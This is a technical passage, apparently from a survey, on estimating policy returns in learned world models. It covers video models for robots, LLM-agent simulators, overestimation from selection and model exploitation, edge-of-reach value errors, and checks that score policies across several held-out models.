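Evaluating a robot policy that acts on camera images requires a world model that predicts images. The model takes the current frames and the robot's next actions and generates the next stretch of video. The policy chooses its next actions from the generated frames, and at the end a person or another model labels the video a success or failure. The estimated success rate is the fraction of successes over many episodes.

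The main reason to estimate a policy's return in a learned model is that testing it on a real robot takes so much human work. *GigaWorld-1* cites an earlier robot study in which 2,500 real trials took 100 hours of human work. The robot also does not start each real trial from exactly the same position.

*GigaWorld-1* built a benchmark of 2,989 recorded trajectories from eight tasks. About half came from people operating the robot remotely and half from policies, including failed attempts. Seven video models were given the first frames of withheld episodes and generated the rest. The study also used 324,000 simulated segments from more than 100 teams' entries in a public competition. A complete episode takes 20 to 30 segments, so that is roughly 11,000 to 16,000 episodes.

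Three people rated each episode from 0 to 3. An episode that ends with the same outcome as the real trial gets 2 or 3 points, depending on how faithful the video is. An episode with the wrong outcome gets at most 1 point, however convincing it looks.

The study concludes that reliable evaluation depends mostly on whether the video keeps following the robot's actions over a long rollout, and less on whether it looks realistic over a short one. This resembles the difference between one-step and long-rollout error in ordinary dynamics models. The study's own model, designed around this finding, scored 14.9% higher than strong competitors on the main measure of agreement with real outcomes. That gain is relative, so users can't infer from it how many percentage points a predicted success rate might be off by.

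The benchmark may also be somewhat easier than ordinary use, because it leaves out rollouts whose outcome was still ambiguous after people checked them. Borderline attempts, in which an object almost slips or ends up half in place, are probably among the hardest to simulate.

### Invented successes

Most recordings of robots show them succeeding. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, point out that models trained on such data learn little about what follows a badly timed grip or a misplaced arm. In the recordings, a gripper that closes near a cup almost always lifts it. If a policy closes the gripper two centimetres to the side, the model has few examples of an empty gripper and may generate a video of a successful lift when the real gripper would have missed the cup.

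This error raises the scores of weak policies most, because they fail more often and so give the model more failures to turn into successes. Suppose a model shows every real success correctly but turns a share f of real failures into successes. A policy with a real success rate p then gets an estimate of

p + f(1 − p)

With f = 0.4, a policy with a true success rate of 90% gets an estimate of 94%, which is 4 percentage points too high. A policy with a true success rate of 20% gets an estimate of 52%, which is 32 points too high.

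If f is the same for every policy, the estimates lie on a straight line, and the Pearson and Spearman correlations are exactly 1. Correlations alone would therefore not reveal this model's error. But the invented successes shrink the difference between the two policies from 70 points to 42, so it takes more rollouts to tell similar policies apart.

In practice, f probably depends on how a policy fails, because a near miss looks more like a success than an arm moving in the wrong direction does. Suppose one policy succeeds 20% of the time and fails mostly by near misses, and the model turns 60% of its failures into successes. Its estimated success rate is 68%. Another policy succeeds 50% of the time and fails in obvious ways, and the model turns only 10% of its failures into successes. Its estimate is 55%, so the model ranks the weaker policy first.

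One remedy is to record failures and train on them, as *GigaWorld-1* does with its policy rollouts. To avoid needing such recordings, Tu and colleagues alter the actions from successful demonstrations, for example by shifting the arm or changing when the gripper closes. The model generates several videos for each altered sequence, and further training rewards those that follow the actions and look physically plausible. This should make the model less likely to generate a video in which the cup rises untouched. But there is no real recording of the altered actions, and often more than one outcome is plausible. If the gripper only grazes the cup, the cup might tip over or stay upright, and the model can't learn from these rewards how often each would really happen.

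### Language-model agents

Some agents built on language models act by writing text, such as a search query or the name of a button on a web page. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, trained a model in which such agents can be scored. It compresses each observation, such as a web page, into 64 numbers. After the agent acts, a diffusion network generates the 64 numbers for the next observation, and another network converts them into a form the agent can read. For each setting, they trained on 256 to 744 recorded episodes, none from the agent under test.

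The experiments cover question answering (HotpotQA), science tasks (ScienceWorld), household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop), all in text. Each of the five settings has five policies, made from one agent by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. The real scores come from 64 to 128 episodes per policy. The table shows the 0% and 100% policies for each setting.

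| Setting | Real, no random actions | Estimate | Real, all random actions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.065 | 0.364 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.141 | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.478 |
| ALFWorld, first agent | 0.153 | 0.554 | 0.000 | 0.541 |
| ALFWorld, second agent | 0.250 | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.778 |
| WebShop | 0.073 | 0.484 | 0.032 | 0.458 |

All 25 estimates are too high, by 0.30 to 0.78. But the rank correlations range from 0.67 to 0.90 across the five settings, and the correlation is 0.81 for a pool of ten HotpotQA policies from two agents.

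On HotpotQA the estimates are too high by a nearly constant amount. Running the unaltered agent in the real environment would show that its estimate is 0.343 too high, and subtracting 0.343 from the other four estimates would bring each within 0.05 of its real score. On ALFWorld this correction fails. The second agent's estimate is 0.542 too high, and subtracting that from the estimate for purely random actions leaves 0.236, although their real score is 0. Random actions would still look almost as good as the agent, which really scores 0.250. For the first ALFWorld agent, the real score falls from 0.153 to 0 while the estimate falls by only 0.013.

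The estimates may not be on the same scale as the real scores. The main text defines the estimate as a sum of predicted rewards, but the pseudocode takes a bank of successes as an input and gives each rollout its highest cosine similarity (a measure of how alike two lists of numbers are). If the experiments used that version, an estimate of 0.508 is a similarity score, not a predicted success rate. It could still be useful for ranking policies.

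Only 3.5% to 12.5% of the recorded episodes were successes, so a surplus of successful recordings does not explain these numbers. The authors did, however, repeat each successful episode five times in training to make up for their rarity.

The way the model generates observations may contribute to the error. It favours observations that would make the agent's later actions likely. A real web page does not depend on which agent will read it next, so this steering moves the simulation away from the real dynamics. STITCH-OPE steers its trajectories in a similar way but also pushes them away from the behaviour policy. Goli and colleagues show in a small example that, without this push, the trajectories stay too close to the recorded behaviour. Liu and colleagues leave it out because they treat the behaviour policy as unknown. The steering does improve the ranking of policies, since the correlation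 on WebShop fell from 0.90 to 0.30 without it, but Liu and colleagues did not report how it changes the size of the estimates.

The ranking results are also fragile. Halving the 64 numbers to 32 changed the correlation on WebShop from 0.90 to −1.00. With the second ALFWorld agent, five runs that differed only in their random seed gave correlations from −0.50 to 1.00, and the reported 0.80 was calculated after averaging the estimates over the runs. A model's losses on withheld data were not consistently related to its accuracy in scoring policies, unlike those of the best-fitting models in Zhang and colleagues' control tasks.

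### How many policies a correlation rests on

Five policies can be ranked in 120 different orders. Five of these have a rank correlation of at least 0.9 with the true order: the true order itself and the four that swap two neighbours. Random guessing would therefore reach 0.9 about once in 24 attempts. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, weighted importance sampling reached 0.90 in two settings and 0.97 in a third, which they attribute to rounding errors that produced ties.

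Policies made by adding random actions are also unusually easy to rank, because a method only has to detect the randomness. In this setting, the usual formula for fitted Q-evaluation gives estimates that fall linearly as the share of random actions rises, whatever the method has learned about the task. With that formula, fitted Q-evaluation had a rank correlation of about 0.9 in every setting. After Liu and colleagues removed this artefact, its average rank correlation was 0.10.

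A standard approximation indicates how much the number of policies matters. It assumes that the policies are a random sample from a larger population and that their returns are roughly normally distributed.

| Policies tested | 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 on five policies, and resampling gave them an interval of 0.11 to 1.00. Published error margins often leave out the uncertainty that comes from testing so few policies. Goli and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 ± 0.01 for STITCH-OPE on HalfCheetah, but the margin comes from repeating the experiment with different random seeds on the same ten policies. For a new set of policies, the approximation gives a range of about 0.53 to 0.97.

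Adding policies, each with its own real trials, is the only way to narrow these intervals; running more simulated rollouts does not help. The real scores are also uncertain. With 64 trials, the standard error of a success rate can be as large as 6 percentage points, so we may not know which of two similar policies is actually better.

The evidence that learned models can rank policies is strongest on simulated control tasks, where several kinds of model have put policies of clearly different quality in roughly the right order on most datasets. The evidence is much weaker for choosing between two good policies, which is often the decision that matters in practice. None of these studies supports treating an estimate as the real return without checking it against some real trials. Those trials should include a weak policy as well as a strong one, because the ALFWorld results show that the error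 can differ greatly between the two.

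## Why does a policy score too highly in the model it was trained in?

Errors in a model can inflate the score of any policy, even one trained without it. Training a policy in the model can inflate the score further. The policy's predicted return may rise during training because the policy has improved, or because it now benefits from the model's errors. Training uses only the predicted return, so it favors both kinds of gain equally. Model exploitation is the gain that comes from the errors and disappears in the real environment.

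### Choosing the highest of several estimates

Picking the policy with the best score is enough to overestimate its return. Suppose ten policies each have a real return of 100, and one model scores them all with independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Each policy's score is correct on average, but the highest of the ten is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen policy therefore scores about 115.4 on average, although its real return is 100.

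The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. The highest score among 100 such policies averages about 125, and among 1,000 it averages about 132.

Choosing by score is still worthwhile if the policies' real returns differ. Suppose these also vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The best-scoring of ten policies then has a score of about 121.8 and a real return of about 110.9. Half of its apparent advantage is error, because real differences and errors contribute equally to the spread of the scores.

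The general result needs no normal distribution. Let Ĵ(π) be the estimated return of policy π, and assume that it is unbiased: its average over all the models we might have obtained is the real return J(π). In each of those models, the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for any particular policy. The average of the highest estimate is therefore at least J(π). This is true for every policy, including the best one, so

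E[max Ĵ(π)] ≥ max J(π)

This is an example of Jensen's inequality. The average of a convex function's values, such as the maximum, is at least the function's value at the average. For the maximum, the two are equal if the same policy has the highest estimate in every model.

Muratore and colleagues call the difference between the two sides the simulation optimization bias. They estimate a policy's return by averaging it over n sampled domains, and they treat its average over all possible domains as the real return.

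Suppose the southern floor of the hall is equally likely to be fast, as in model A, or slow, as in model B. The southern route then has an average return of 40.7, which is better than the northern route's 34.9. If we sample one floor, we choose the southern route when the floor is fast and the northern route when it is slow. The winning score averages 44.0, which is 3.3 higher than the southern route's average return. This bias falls to 1.7 with two sampled floors and 0.8 with three.

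Muratore and colleagues prove that the bias cannot grow, on average, as the number of domains increases. An average over n + 1 domains equals the mean of the n + 1 averages that each leave out one domain. A single policy must maximise all of those averages together, so it cannot do better than separate policies that each maximise one. This supports training a policy in several models at once, as a method called ME-TRPO does.

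However, the proof assumes that the estimates are unbiased, and averaging over more models does not remove a mistake that they all share.

The simulation optimization bias is also smaller than the chosen policy's average return gap. With one sampled floor, we pick the worse route half the time, so the chosen route's real return averages 37.8 and its return gap averages 44.0 − 37.8 = 6.2. The bias accounts for 3.3 of this gap, and the other 2.9 is the return lost by sometimes choosing the worse route.

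### Training by gradient

Most training does not choose from a list of finished policies. It starts with one policy and repeatedly adjusts its parameters in the direction that raises the predicted return fastest. That direction is the gradient, and it has two parts:

∇J(π, M̂) = ∇J(π, M) + ∇(return gap)

The first part improves the policy, and the second increases how much the model overestimates its return. Near the policy that performs best in the real environment, the first part shrinks towards zero, but the second may not.

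A single small update gains little from error because the policies before and after it visit almost the same states, so their errors are almost the same. If the errors of the ten policies above had a correlation of 0.9, the winner would score only 104.9 on average. But training can make thousands of updates, and it follows the slope of the error rather than selecting among random errors. The errors can also grow during training, whereas their standard deviation stays at 10 in the ten-policy example.

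Suppose a policy's real return is 100 + 20x − 10x², where x measures how far the policy has moved from the behaviour in the log. Suppose also that the model overestimates this return by 6x², an error that is zero when the policy matches the logged behaviour and grows as it moves away.

| Distance x | Real return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 107.5 | 109 |
| 1 | 110 | 116 |
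| 1.5 | 107.5 | 121 |
| 2 | 100 | 124 |
| 2.5 | 87.5 | 125 |

The predicted and real returns both rise until x = 1. After that, the predicted return keeps rising while the real return falls. Training stops at x = 2.5, where the policy is worse than when training began and its return gap is 37.5.

If the model instead underestimates the return by 6x², training stops at x = 0.625. The predicted return there is 106.3 and the real return is 108.6, so the gap is only −2.3. Training moves towards overestimates and away from underestimates, so the average gap is about +18 even if both errors are equally likely.

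Real models tend to have larger errors away from the logged data. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, measured this by fitting a model to one policy's data and testing it on later policies without refitting it. The error increased as the policies diverged from the one that collected the data. More training data made this increase less steep, reducing errors both near the recorded behaviour and some way beyond it.

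### Simulated and actual scores in a video game

The best-known measurements of this kind are from 2018 and used networks that are small by current standards. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a player for a scenario of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room. The return is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and fitted a model that predicts the next image, compressed to 64 numbers, and whether the player dies.

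They then trained the player entirely in the model using an evolution strategy, which generates many variants of a policy, scores them, and generates new variants around the best ones. This is closer to the ten-policy example than gradient training is, but it repeats the selection many times, from new candidates each time.

A setting called the temperature controls how random the model's predictions are. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a player at each of five temperatures and tested each one in the real game over 100 episodes.

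| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game | Return gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

The players trained at the two lowest temperatures had nearly perfect scores in the model, but in the real game they did no better than random play, which scores 210.

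The gap is largest at a temperature of 0.10, where the monsters in the model never shoot, whatever the player does. An untrained player would presumably also have survived almost to the end, so training probably added little to the high score, and the gap is not a clear example of exploitation. The table doesn't include model scores for random play, which would have shown how much of each gap existed before training.

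Ha and Schmidhuber describe a clearer case from their early experiments. The player found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting in some rollouts. If a fireball began to form anyway, the player could move so that it disappeared. Moving this way has no such effect in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also describes the case.

Two features of the experiment made such tricks easier to find. The policy received the model's internal memory as an input, which is like letting a player read the game engine's memory. Random players also survived for only 210 steps on average, so the recordings contained little data from much longer games. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute failures of this kind mainly to policies that reach states far from the training data.

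Raising the temperature made the game harder in the model than in reality. Fireballs moved less predictably, and the player sometimes died for no visible reason. At a temperature of 1.15, the real score was higher than the predicted one. But Ha and Schmidhuber identified 1.15 as the best setting from scores in the real game. Someone with only the recordings would have seen the predicted score fall with each increase in temperature, from 2,086 to 732, and could not have known that the player with the second-lowest predicted score did best in the real game.

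### Real returns that fall during training

Kidambi and colleagues tested policy training without any protection against model errors. For each of four simulated robots, they fitted a dynamics model to a fixed dataset equivalent to one million time steps from a partly trained policy. They then trained a new policy in the model using gradient updates and measured its return in the real environment throughout training.

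At first, the policies performed about as well as those from some earlier offline methods that use no dynamics model. But after a few hundred updates, the real return fell quickly for the hopper, the walker and HalfCheetah. The fourth robot, a four-legged one called Ant, did not show the same decline.

This is the pattern in the table of distances, where the real return rises and then falls. Kidambi and colleagues plotted only the real returns of these unprotected policies, so their graph does not show how large the return gap became. Unstable gradient training, rather than model errors, could also have caused the fall. Their full method, MOReL, penalises policies for entering states where its models disagree. It improved almost steadily with the same type of gradient training, which is better evidence that model errors were the cause.

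Stopping early would have kept most of the benefit. But only the real returns showed when to stop, and they are unavailable in the offline setting.

### When predicted returns stay close to real ones

Training in a model does not always inflate the score. For their method, MBPO, Janner and colleagues compared a trained policy's return in the model with its return in the real environment. On the simulated hopper, the two were highly correlated. On their other tasks, the models were not always as accurate, but the predicted returns were generally too low, whereas exploitation would make them too high.

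MBPO starts each simulated rollout from a state recorded in the real environment and runs it for only a few steps, so the policy has little opportunity to reach a badly modelled state. On the hopper, the rollout length increased from 1 to 15 steps during training. When Janner and colleagues tried 200-step rollouts on this task, the model was still accurate enough to learn from, although training went less well than with shorter rollouts. At 500 steps, it was too inaccurate for effective learning.

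MBPO also keeps collecting real data with the current policy and refitting the model. If the policy moves towards a state because the model overestimates the return from it, the next batch of real data is likely to include that state or others near it, and refitting can then correct the error. This correction isn't possible with a fixed dataset, so MBPO's results do not show that short rollouts alone would be enough offline.

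One plausible reason the predicted returns were too low is that small random errors usually hurt a robot that has to keep its balance. A slightly wrong position is more likely to make a simulated hopper fall than to help it hop faster. The Doom player trained at a temperature of 1.15 also scored lower in the model than in the real game, and that model was also more random than the real game.

Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, compared predicted and actual returns for a method that plans while it acts. At every time step, the method starts from the current real state, uses the model to simulate five short sequences of actions, and improves each by one gradient step. It then carries out only the first action of the best sequence. Predicted and actual returns differed little over ten test episodes with each of three random seeds, but the comparison covers only one task, swinging up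 a two-part pendulum called Acrobot.

Spieler and Behnke attribute the small differences to the short planning horizon, 15 steps in this version, and to the frequent replanning. The search was also weak, evaluating the model 75 times per time step, compared with 120,000 for a standard method that samples many action sequences. By the logic of the ten-policy example, a search through fewer candidates is less likely to find a large error in its favour. They also note that their plans stay close to the policy's usual actions, so the search is less likely to query the model far from its training data.

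Both methods start short simulations from real states and learn from new real data during training. Ha and Schmidhuber's player and Kidambi and colleagues' unprotected policies had neither protection in full, because their data were fixed before training began. The two groups of results are therefore compatible, and a small gap in MBPO is weak evidence that the gap will be small for a policy trained for thousands of updates on a fixed log.

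### Overestimation with perfect dynamics

Short rollouts create a different problem. They do not reach the end of an episode, so training relies on a value function Q for the rest of the return, and updates Q from simulated transitions. For a transition from state s to state s′ with reward r, the update moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

The value of s′ serves as part of the target, but this transition does not correct it. That requires another transition starting from s′.

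*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes states whose values are used to update other values but are never updated themselves. If every rollout starts from a state in the dataset and lasts k steps, there may be states that no policy can reach in fewer than k steps. These "edge-of-reach" states appear only at the end of a rollout, so no transition starts from them.

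Suppose the robot's log covers only the northern half of the hall, and a perfect model simulates two moves from any recorded tile. Training corrects the value of a tile one move into the southern half, because a rollout can continue from it. A tile two moves in can only be the last in a rollout, so its value is never corrected. If the value network happens to assign that tile a value of 90, as though the east door were one move away, the recorded tile two moves back gets a value of about 0.9² × 90 = 73, and the robot learns to go south.

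The error can also compound during training. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so raising the values of the northern tiles tends to raise those of the unvisited southern tiles too. These raised values then become targets in the next round. Policy training adds to the error by favouring the actions with the highest values, which are often the most overestimated.

To test the explanation, Sims and colleagues took MOBILE, a leading method that penalises uncertainty about the dynamics, and replaced its learned model with the true dynamics. This removed the uncertainty, so the penalty was zero. They used nine datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark, and scored returns on a scale where 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is that of an expert.

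| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
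| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

With perfect dynamics, MOBILE's score fell below 20 on five of the nine datasets. RAVL, Sims and colleagues' proposed remedy, uses the lowest estimate from a group of value functions and did well on all nine. An earlier version of the study, by Sims, Lu and Teh (2024), also included data from random behaviour. Scores for the hopper and the walker were again lower with the true dynamics than with an older penalised method that used a learned model, and HalfCheetah's scores changed little.

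The test shows that training can fail even when the dynamics have no errors. It does not show that a more accurate model is harmful in itself, because making the dynamics perfect also removes the penalty.

Sims and colleagues found more direct evidence in a small artificial task in which a point moves across a plane and earns more reward near a goal. Rollouts used the exact dynamics but lasted 10 steps instead of the full 30. The policy improved at first, then began heading for edge-of-reach states and eventually ignored the reward. Supplying the correct values at only the edge-of-reach states, which changed the values of 0.4% of states over training, solved the problem completely. This fix is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the correct values in advance, but it shows that wrong values at edge-of-reach states caused the failure in this task.

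They also checked whether exaggerated rewards could explain the failures on D4RL with learned models. On one walker dataset, the estimated values exceeded 10¹⁰ when training without a penalty. The rewards in the model averaged 3.96 per step, the same as the true rewards. With γ = 0.99, rewards of that size can add up to only about 400, so the excess must have come from the value function. Predicted rewards were also close to the true ones on a HalfCheetah and a hopper dataset.

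### Which explanation covers which failure

The edge-of-reach problem cannot explain the Doom results, because Ha and Schmidhuber used no value function and scored each player by its survival time over whole simulated episodes. The inflated scores therefore came from errors in the model. Such errors cannot explain the results of the tests with true dynamics, where there were none to exploit.

The cause is harder to identify for Kidambi and colleagues' unprotected policies. Model exploitation is more likely than errors in value estimates, because their gradient method differs from the procedure in which Sims and colleagues found such errors. But a graph of real returns alone cannot rule those errors out.

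The new real data that MBPO collects probably also reduce the problem of edge-of-reach states, which can arise because it uses short rollouts and a value function. Once the policy has visited a state in the real environment, later rollouts can start there, and training corrects that state's value.

Sims and colleagues argue that penalties for model uncertainty work on D4RL largely by accident, because they discourage policies from going where edge-of-reach states tend to be. In support, they report modest correlations, from 0.27 to 0.49 on three datasets, between one such penalty and the disagreement among value functions. They say that their conclusion depends on the benchmark's models being very accurate, and that the two problems could occur together elsewhere. In their tests on tasks with camera images, keeping a penalty for model uncertainty worked better than removing it.

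The error in value estimates can also change direction within a single training run. Spieler and Behnke examined a related planning method on a simulated running dog, a much harder task than Acrobot, and found that the method's value estimates were too high early in training and too low by the end.

The source of a finished policy's predicted return matters because a value function can contain edge-of-reach errors. The average return over full-length rollouts in the model avoids these errors, provided the rollouts don't use a value function to fill in later rewards. Comparing the two requires no real trials. If the value function predicts 10,000 and full-length rollouts in the same model average 300, the value function is wrong about that model. If both give 300, the value function is probably sound, but the policy may still be exploiting the model, which only evidence from outside the model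 can reveal.

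## How can several models show that a return depends on one of them?

Running a policy in a second model can show whether an apparent improvement is real or comes from an error in the training model, provided the second model does not have the same error. In the hall, the southern route's score falls from 53 in model A to 28 in model B. The comparison works with any number of models and policies, and some training methods use a form of it to decide when to stop.

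### A table of policies against models

Suppose we fit four models to the same log. We train policy P in model 1, policy Q in model 2 and policy R in model 3, and we train nothing in model 4. We then run every policy in every model, using the same model for the whole episode, and average the return over 400 rollouts for each pair of policy and model.

| Policy | Trained in | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
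|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Model 1 | 82 | 78 | 80 | 80 |
| Q | Model 2 | 60 | 95 | 55 | 65 |
| R | Model 3 | 90 | 50 | 70 | 70 |

Self-evaluation scores each policy only in the model it was trained in, so it ranks Q first with 95, ahead of P with 82 and R with 70. But P scores about 80 in every model, while Q scores at most 65 outside its own.

Two working measures summarise each row. Return-level disagreement is the standard deviation of a policy's estimated returns across the models. (Models can predict different next states and still give the same return, so this is not the same as disagreement about single steps.) The entries also contain sampling noise, which would make them differ even if all four models were identical. If the rollouts in different models are independent, we can remove the noise by subtracting its variance:

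(return-level disagreement)² = variance of the averages − mean of their squared standard errors

If single rollouts have a standard deviation of 20, each average of 400 rollouts has a standard error of 20/√400 = 1. P's four averages have a variance of 2.7, so its return-level disagreement is √(2.7 − 1²), or about 1.3. If the subtraction gives a negative number, we count the disagreement as zero.

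The other measure, the held-out drop, is the policy's score in its training model minus its mean score in held-out models. Held-out models are those that were not used to train or select the policy.

| Policy | Return-level disagreement | Held-out drop |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Q | 17.9 | 35.0 |
| R | 16.3 | 0.0 |

R shows why both measures are useful. Its scores in the held-out models average 70, the same as in its own model, so there is no sign that training inflated its score. But its return could be anywhere from 50 to 90, depending on which model is right.

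Four models give only a rough estimate of the spread. If R's four returns were independent draws from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation would run from about 9 to 61.

If two models give the same policy different scores, at least one of them must be wrong by at least half the difference. Each score is the real return plus that model's return gap, so the difference between two scores equals the difference between the two return gaps. Q's highest and lowest scores are 40 apart, so at least one of those two models must be wrong about Q by 20 or more, whatever Q's real return is. The table isn't enough to tell which one. If Q really earned 95, model 2 would be right and the other three wrong.

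The same reasoning applies to the held-out drop:

held-out drop = return gap in the training model − mean return gap in the held-out models

The drop equals the training model's return gap only if the held-out models' return gaps average to zero.

A drop can also come from a model that overestimates every policy, as Ha and Schmidhuber's model probably did when its monsters never fired. Comparing the columns helps to rule out this explanation, because Model 2 scores P and R lower than the other models do on average. Q's 95 is therefore not part of a general tendency to score policies too high.

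### Why the scoring models must be held out

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, use several models to decide when to stop training. Their method, ME-TRPO, collects real data, fits an ensemble to all the data so far, trains the policy in the ensemble, and repeats. After every five policy updates, it estimates the policy's return in each model. Training continues as long as the return has risen in more than 70% of the models. Otherwise, it allows a limited number of further updates in case the policy recovers, then goes back to collecting data.

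With five models, an update passes if the estimated return improves in at least four. The size of the change doesn't matter, so an update that raises the return by 1 in four models and lowers it by 50 in the fifth still passes. An update with no real effect can also pass by luck. If each model's estimate were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, four or more would rise 19% of the time.

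When Kurutach and colleagues used a single model on a simulated swimming robot, the predicted return rose during policy training while the real return fell. Results on their test tasks improved as they increased the number of models from one to 5, 10 and 20. Those experiments changed both the training and validation models, so they do not show how much the stopping rule contributed.

A separate experiment changed only the stopping rule. The ensemble rule did well across the tasks, while stopping after a fixed number of updates worked only if the number was right. A rule that used the policy's real return was not the best. Kurutach and colleagues explain that it stopped training too cautiously, so the policy explored too little to produce good data for the next models. With a fixed log there is no next round of data, so this result is only weak evidence about which rule would find the best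 policy offline.

ME-TRPO validates the policy in the same models used to train it. These models share their data and differ only in their initial weights and the order of the training batches. With a single model, Kurutach and colleagues found that testing the policy from new start states was not enough, because the model kept making the same mistakes. Using several models makes it harder for the policy to exploit any one of them, but their scores are still not independent of training.

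Suppose five models score each of the ten policies that have a real return of 100, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 10, and we choose the policy with the highest average score. The error in an average of five scores has a standard deviation of 10/√5, or about 4.5, so the chosen policy's average score is about 106.9. Each of the five models overestimates that policy's return by about 6.9 on average.

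The disagreement among those five models does not reveal this. If the errors are normally distributed, the spread of five scores is independent of their average, so the models disagree about the winner no more than about any other policy. A sixth model that was not used to choose the policy, and whose errors are also independent, scores the winner at 100 on average, so the held-out drop averages the full 6.9.

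The sixth model is no longer held out once we use it to choose a policy. If we scored ten finished policies in it and kept the best, the winning policy's score would be inflated too, and we would need a seventh model to check it. The same concern arises without learned models. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) recommend a separate validation step for choosing among the policies from a training run.

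### Comparing a policy with others trained elsewhere

A policy may score lower in another model because the task is harder there. For example, every southern crossing takes longer on a slower floor. To tell whether the southern route is still a good choice, we need to know what other policies would earn on the same floor.

Muratore and colleagues' training method, SPOTA, makes this comparison. Its domains are physics simulators with randomly drawn parameters, but the procedure could also use learned models. SPOTA estimates a policy's optimality gap, which is the best average return any policy could achieve over all possible domains, minus the policy's own average return.

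1. Train a candidate policy in a random sample of simulators.
2. Draw a new sample of simulators and train a reference policy in it, starting from the candidate. Repeat this to get several reference policies.
3. Run the candidate and each reference in that reference's simulators, and subtract the candidate's return from the reference's. Use the same start states and observation noise for both, so that chance affects them alike.
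4. Average the differences and calculate an upper confidence bound on the average by resampling them.
5. Stop if the bound is no higher than a chosen threshold. Otherwise, start again with larger samples of simulators.

The estimated optimality gap tends to be too high because the reference policies trained in the simulators used for the test in step 3, and the candidate did not. Suppose the candidate takes the southern route in the earlier example, where the southern floor is equally likely to be fast or slow. On a fast floor, the reference also goes south, so the difference is zero. On a slow floor, the reference goes north and earns 34.9, compared with 28.2 for the candidate. The average difference is 3.3.

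The candidate's true optimality gap is zero, because the southern route has the higher average return over the two floors. The excess of 3.3 equals the simulation optimization bias calculated earlier for one sampled floor. Muratore and colleagues prove that the two are always equal in expectation. Overestimating the gap is the safer error here, because it makes training continue when it could have stopped.

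This assumes that each reference is the best policy for its own simulators. But training may find only a local optimum, so the candidate sometimes beats the reference in one of the simulators. SPOTA then looks for another reference that does better in that simulator. If there is none, it sets the difference to zero.

The test also requires a lot of simulated data. With ten references, each trained in as many simulators as the candidate, only one eleventh of the data is used to train the policy that people will use. Muratore and colleagues accept this because they could not estimate the gap without the references. They applied the method to two real devices, one that balances a ball on a tilting plate and one that balances a pole on a cart, and the policies worked without any training on the real hardware.

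A policy can have a small optimality gap and still have an inaccurate score. The southern route has an optimality gap of zero over the two floors, but its estimated return in model A is 53 and its real return is 23. The stopping rule also covers only domains from the distribution that produced the simulators. The real floor is slower than both floors in the example, and on it the northern route earns 12 more than the southern one.

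### When the training model gives the most accurate score

A drop in return on a held-out model does not always mean that the training model is wrong. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) built a table of policies against models and compared its entries with the real rewards. MuZero chooses actions by searching through a learned model, which predicts rewards and values but is not trained to reconstruct the next observation.

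He and colleagues trained 20 or 30 MuZero agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the video game Breakout. They saved each agent at several stages of training, then used the model from one stage to evaluate the same agent's policy from another. They measured the absolute difference between the predicted and real rewards over the next ten steps, or five in Breakout.

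Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. On the pole and spacecraft tasks, early models made large errors about later policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps were too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

The opposite happened to policy Q, whose own model was the most suspect. Like MBPO, MuZero keeps collecting data with its current policy, so each model has plenty of recent data about its own policy, which a fixed log doesn't provide. A policy's return in its own model can therefore be the most accurate entry in an online table and the most inflated entry in an offline one.

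An old model is therefore also a poor held-out model for a new policy. If a good policy visits states that were missing from the older data, the old model may score it wrongly even if the model it was trained in scores it correctly. He et al. report only the size of the errors, so their results do not show whether early models would score later policies too high or too low. Before attributing a drop in score to the training model, it is worth checking that the held-out models had comparable data about the states the policy visits.

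In another test, they found that the errors depend on the actions as well as on the stage of training. They evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions for the pole task and of four actions for the other two. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

Both tests are easier for the model than a full rollout because they cover only a few steps and the actions do not depend on the model's predicted states. In a full rollout, a wrong predicted state can lead the policy to choose a different action.

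### Scoring with independent data

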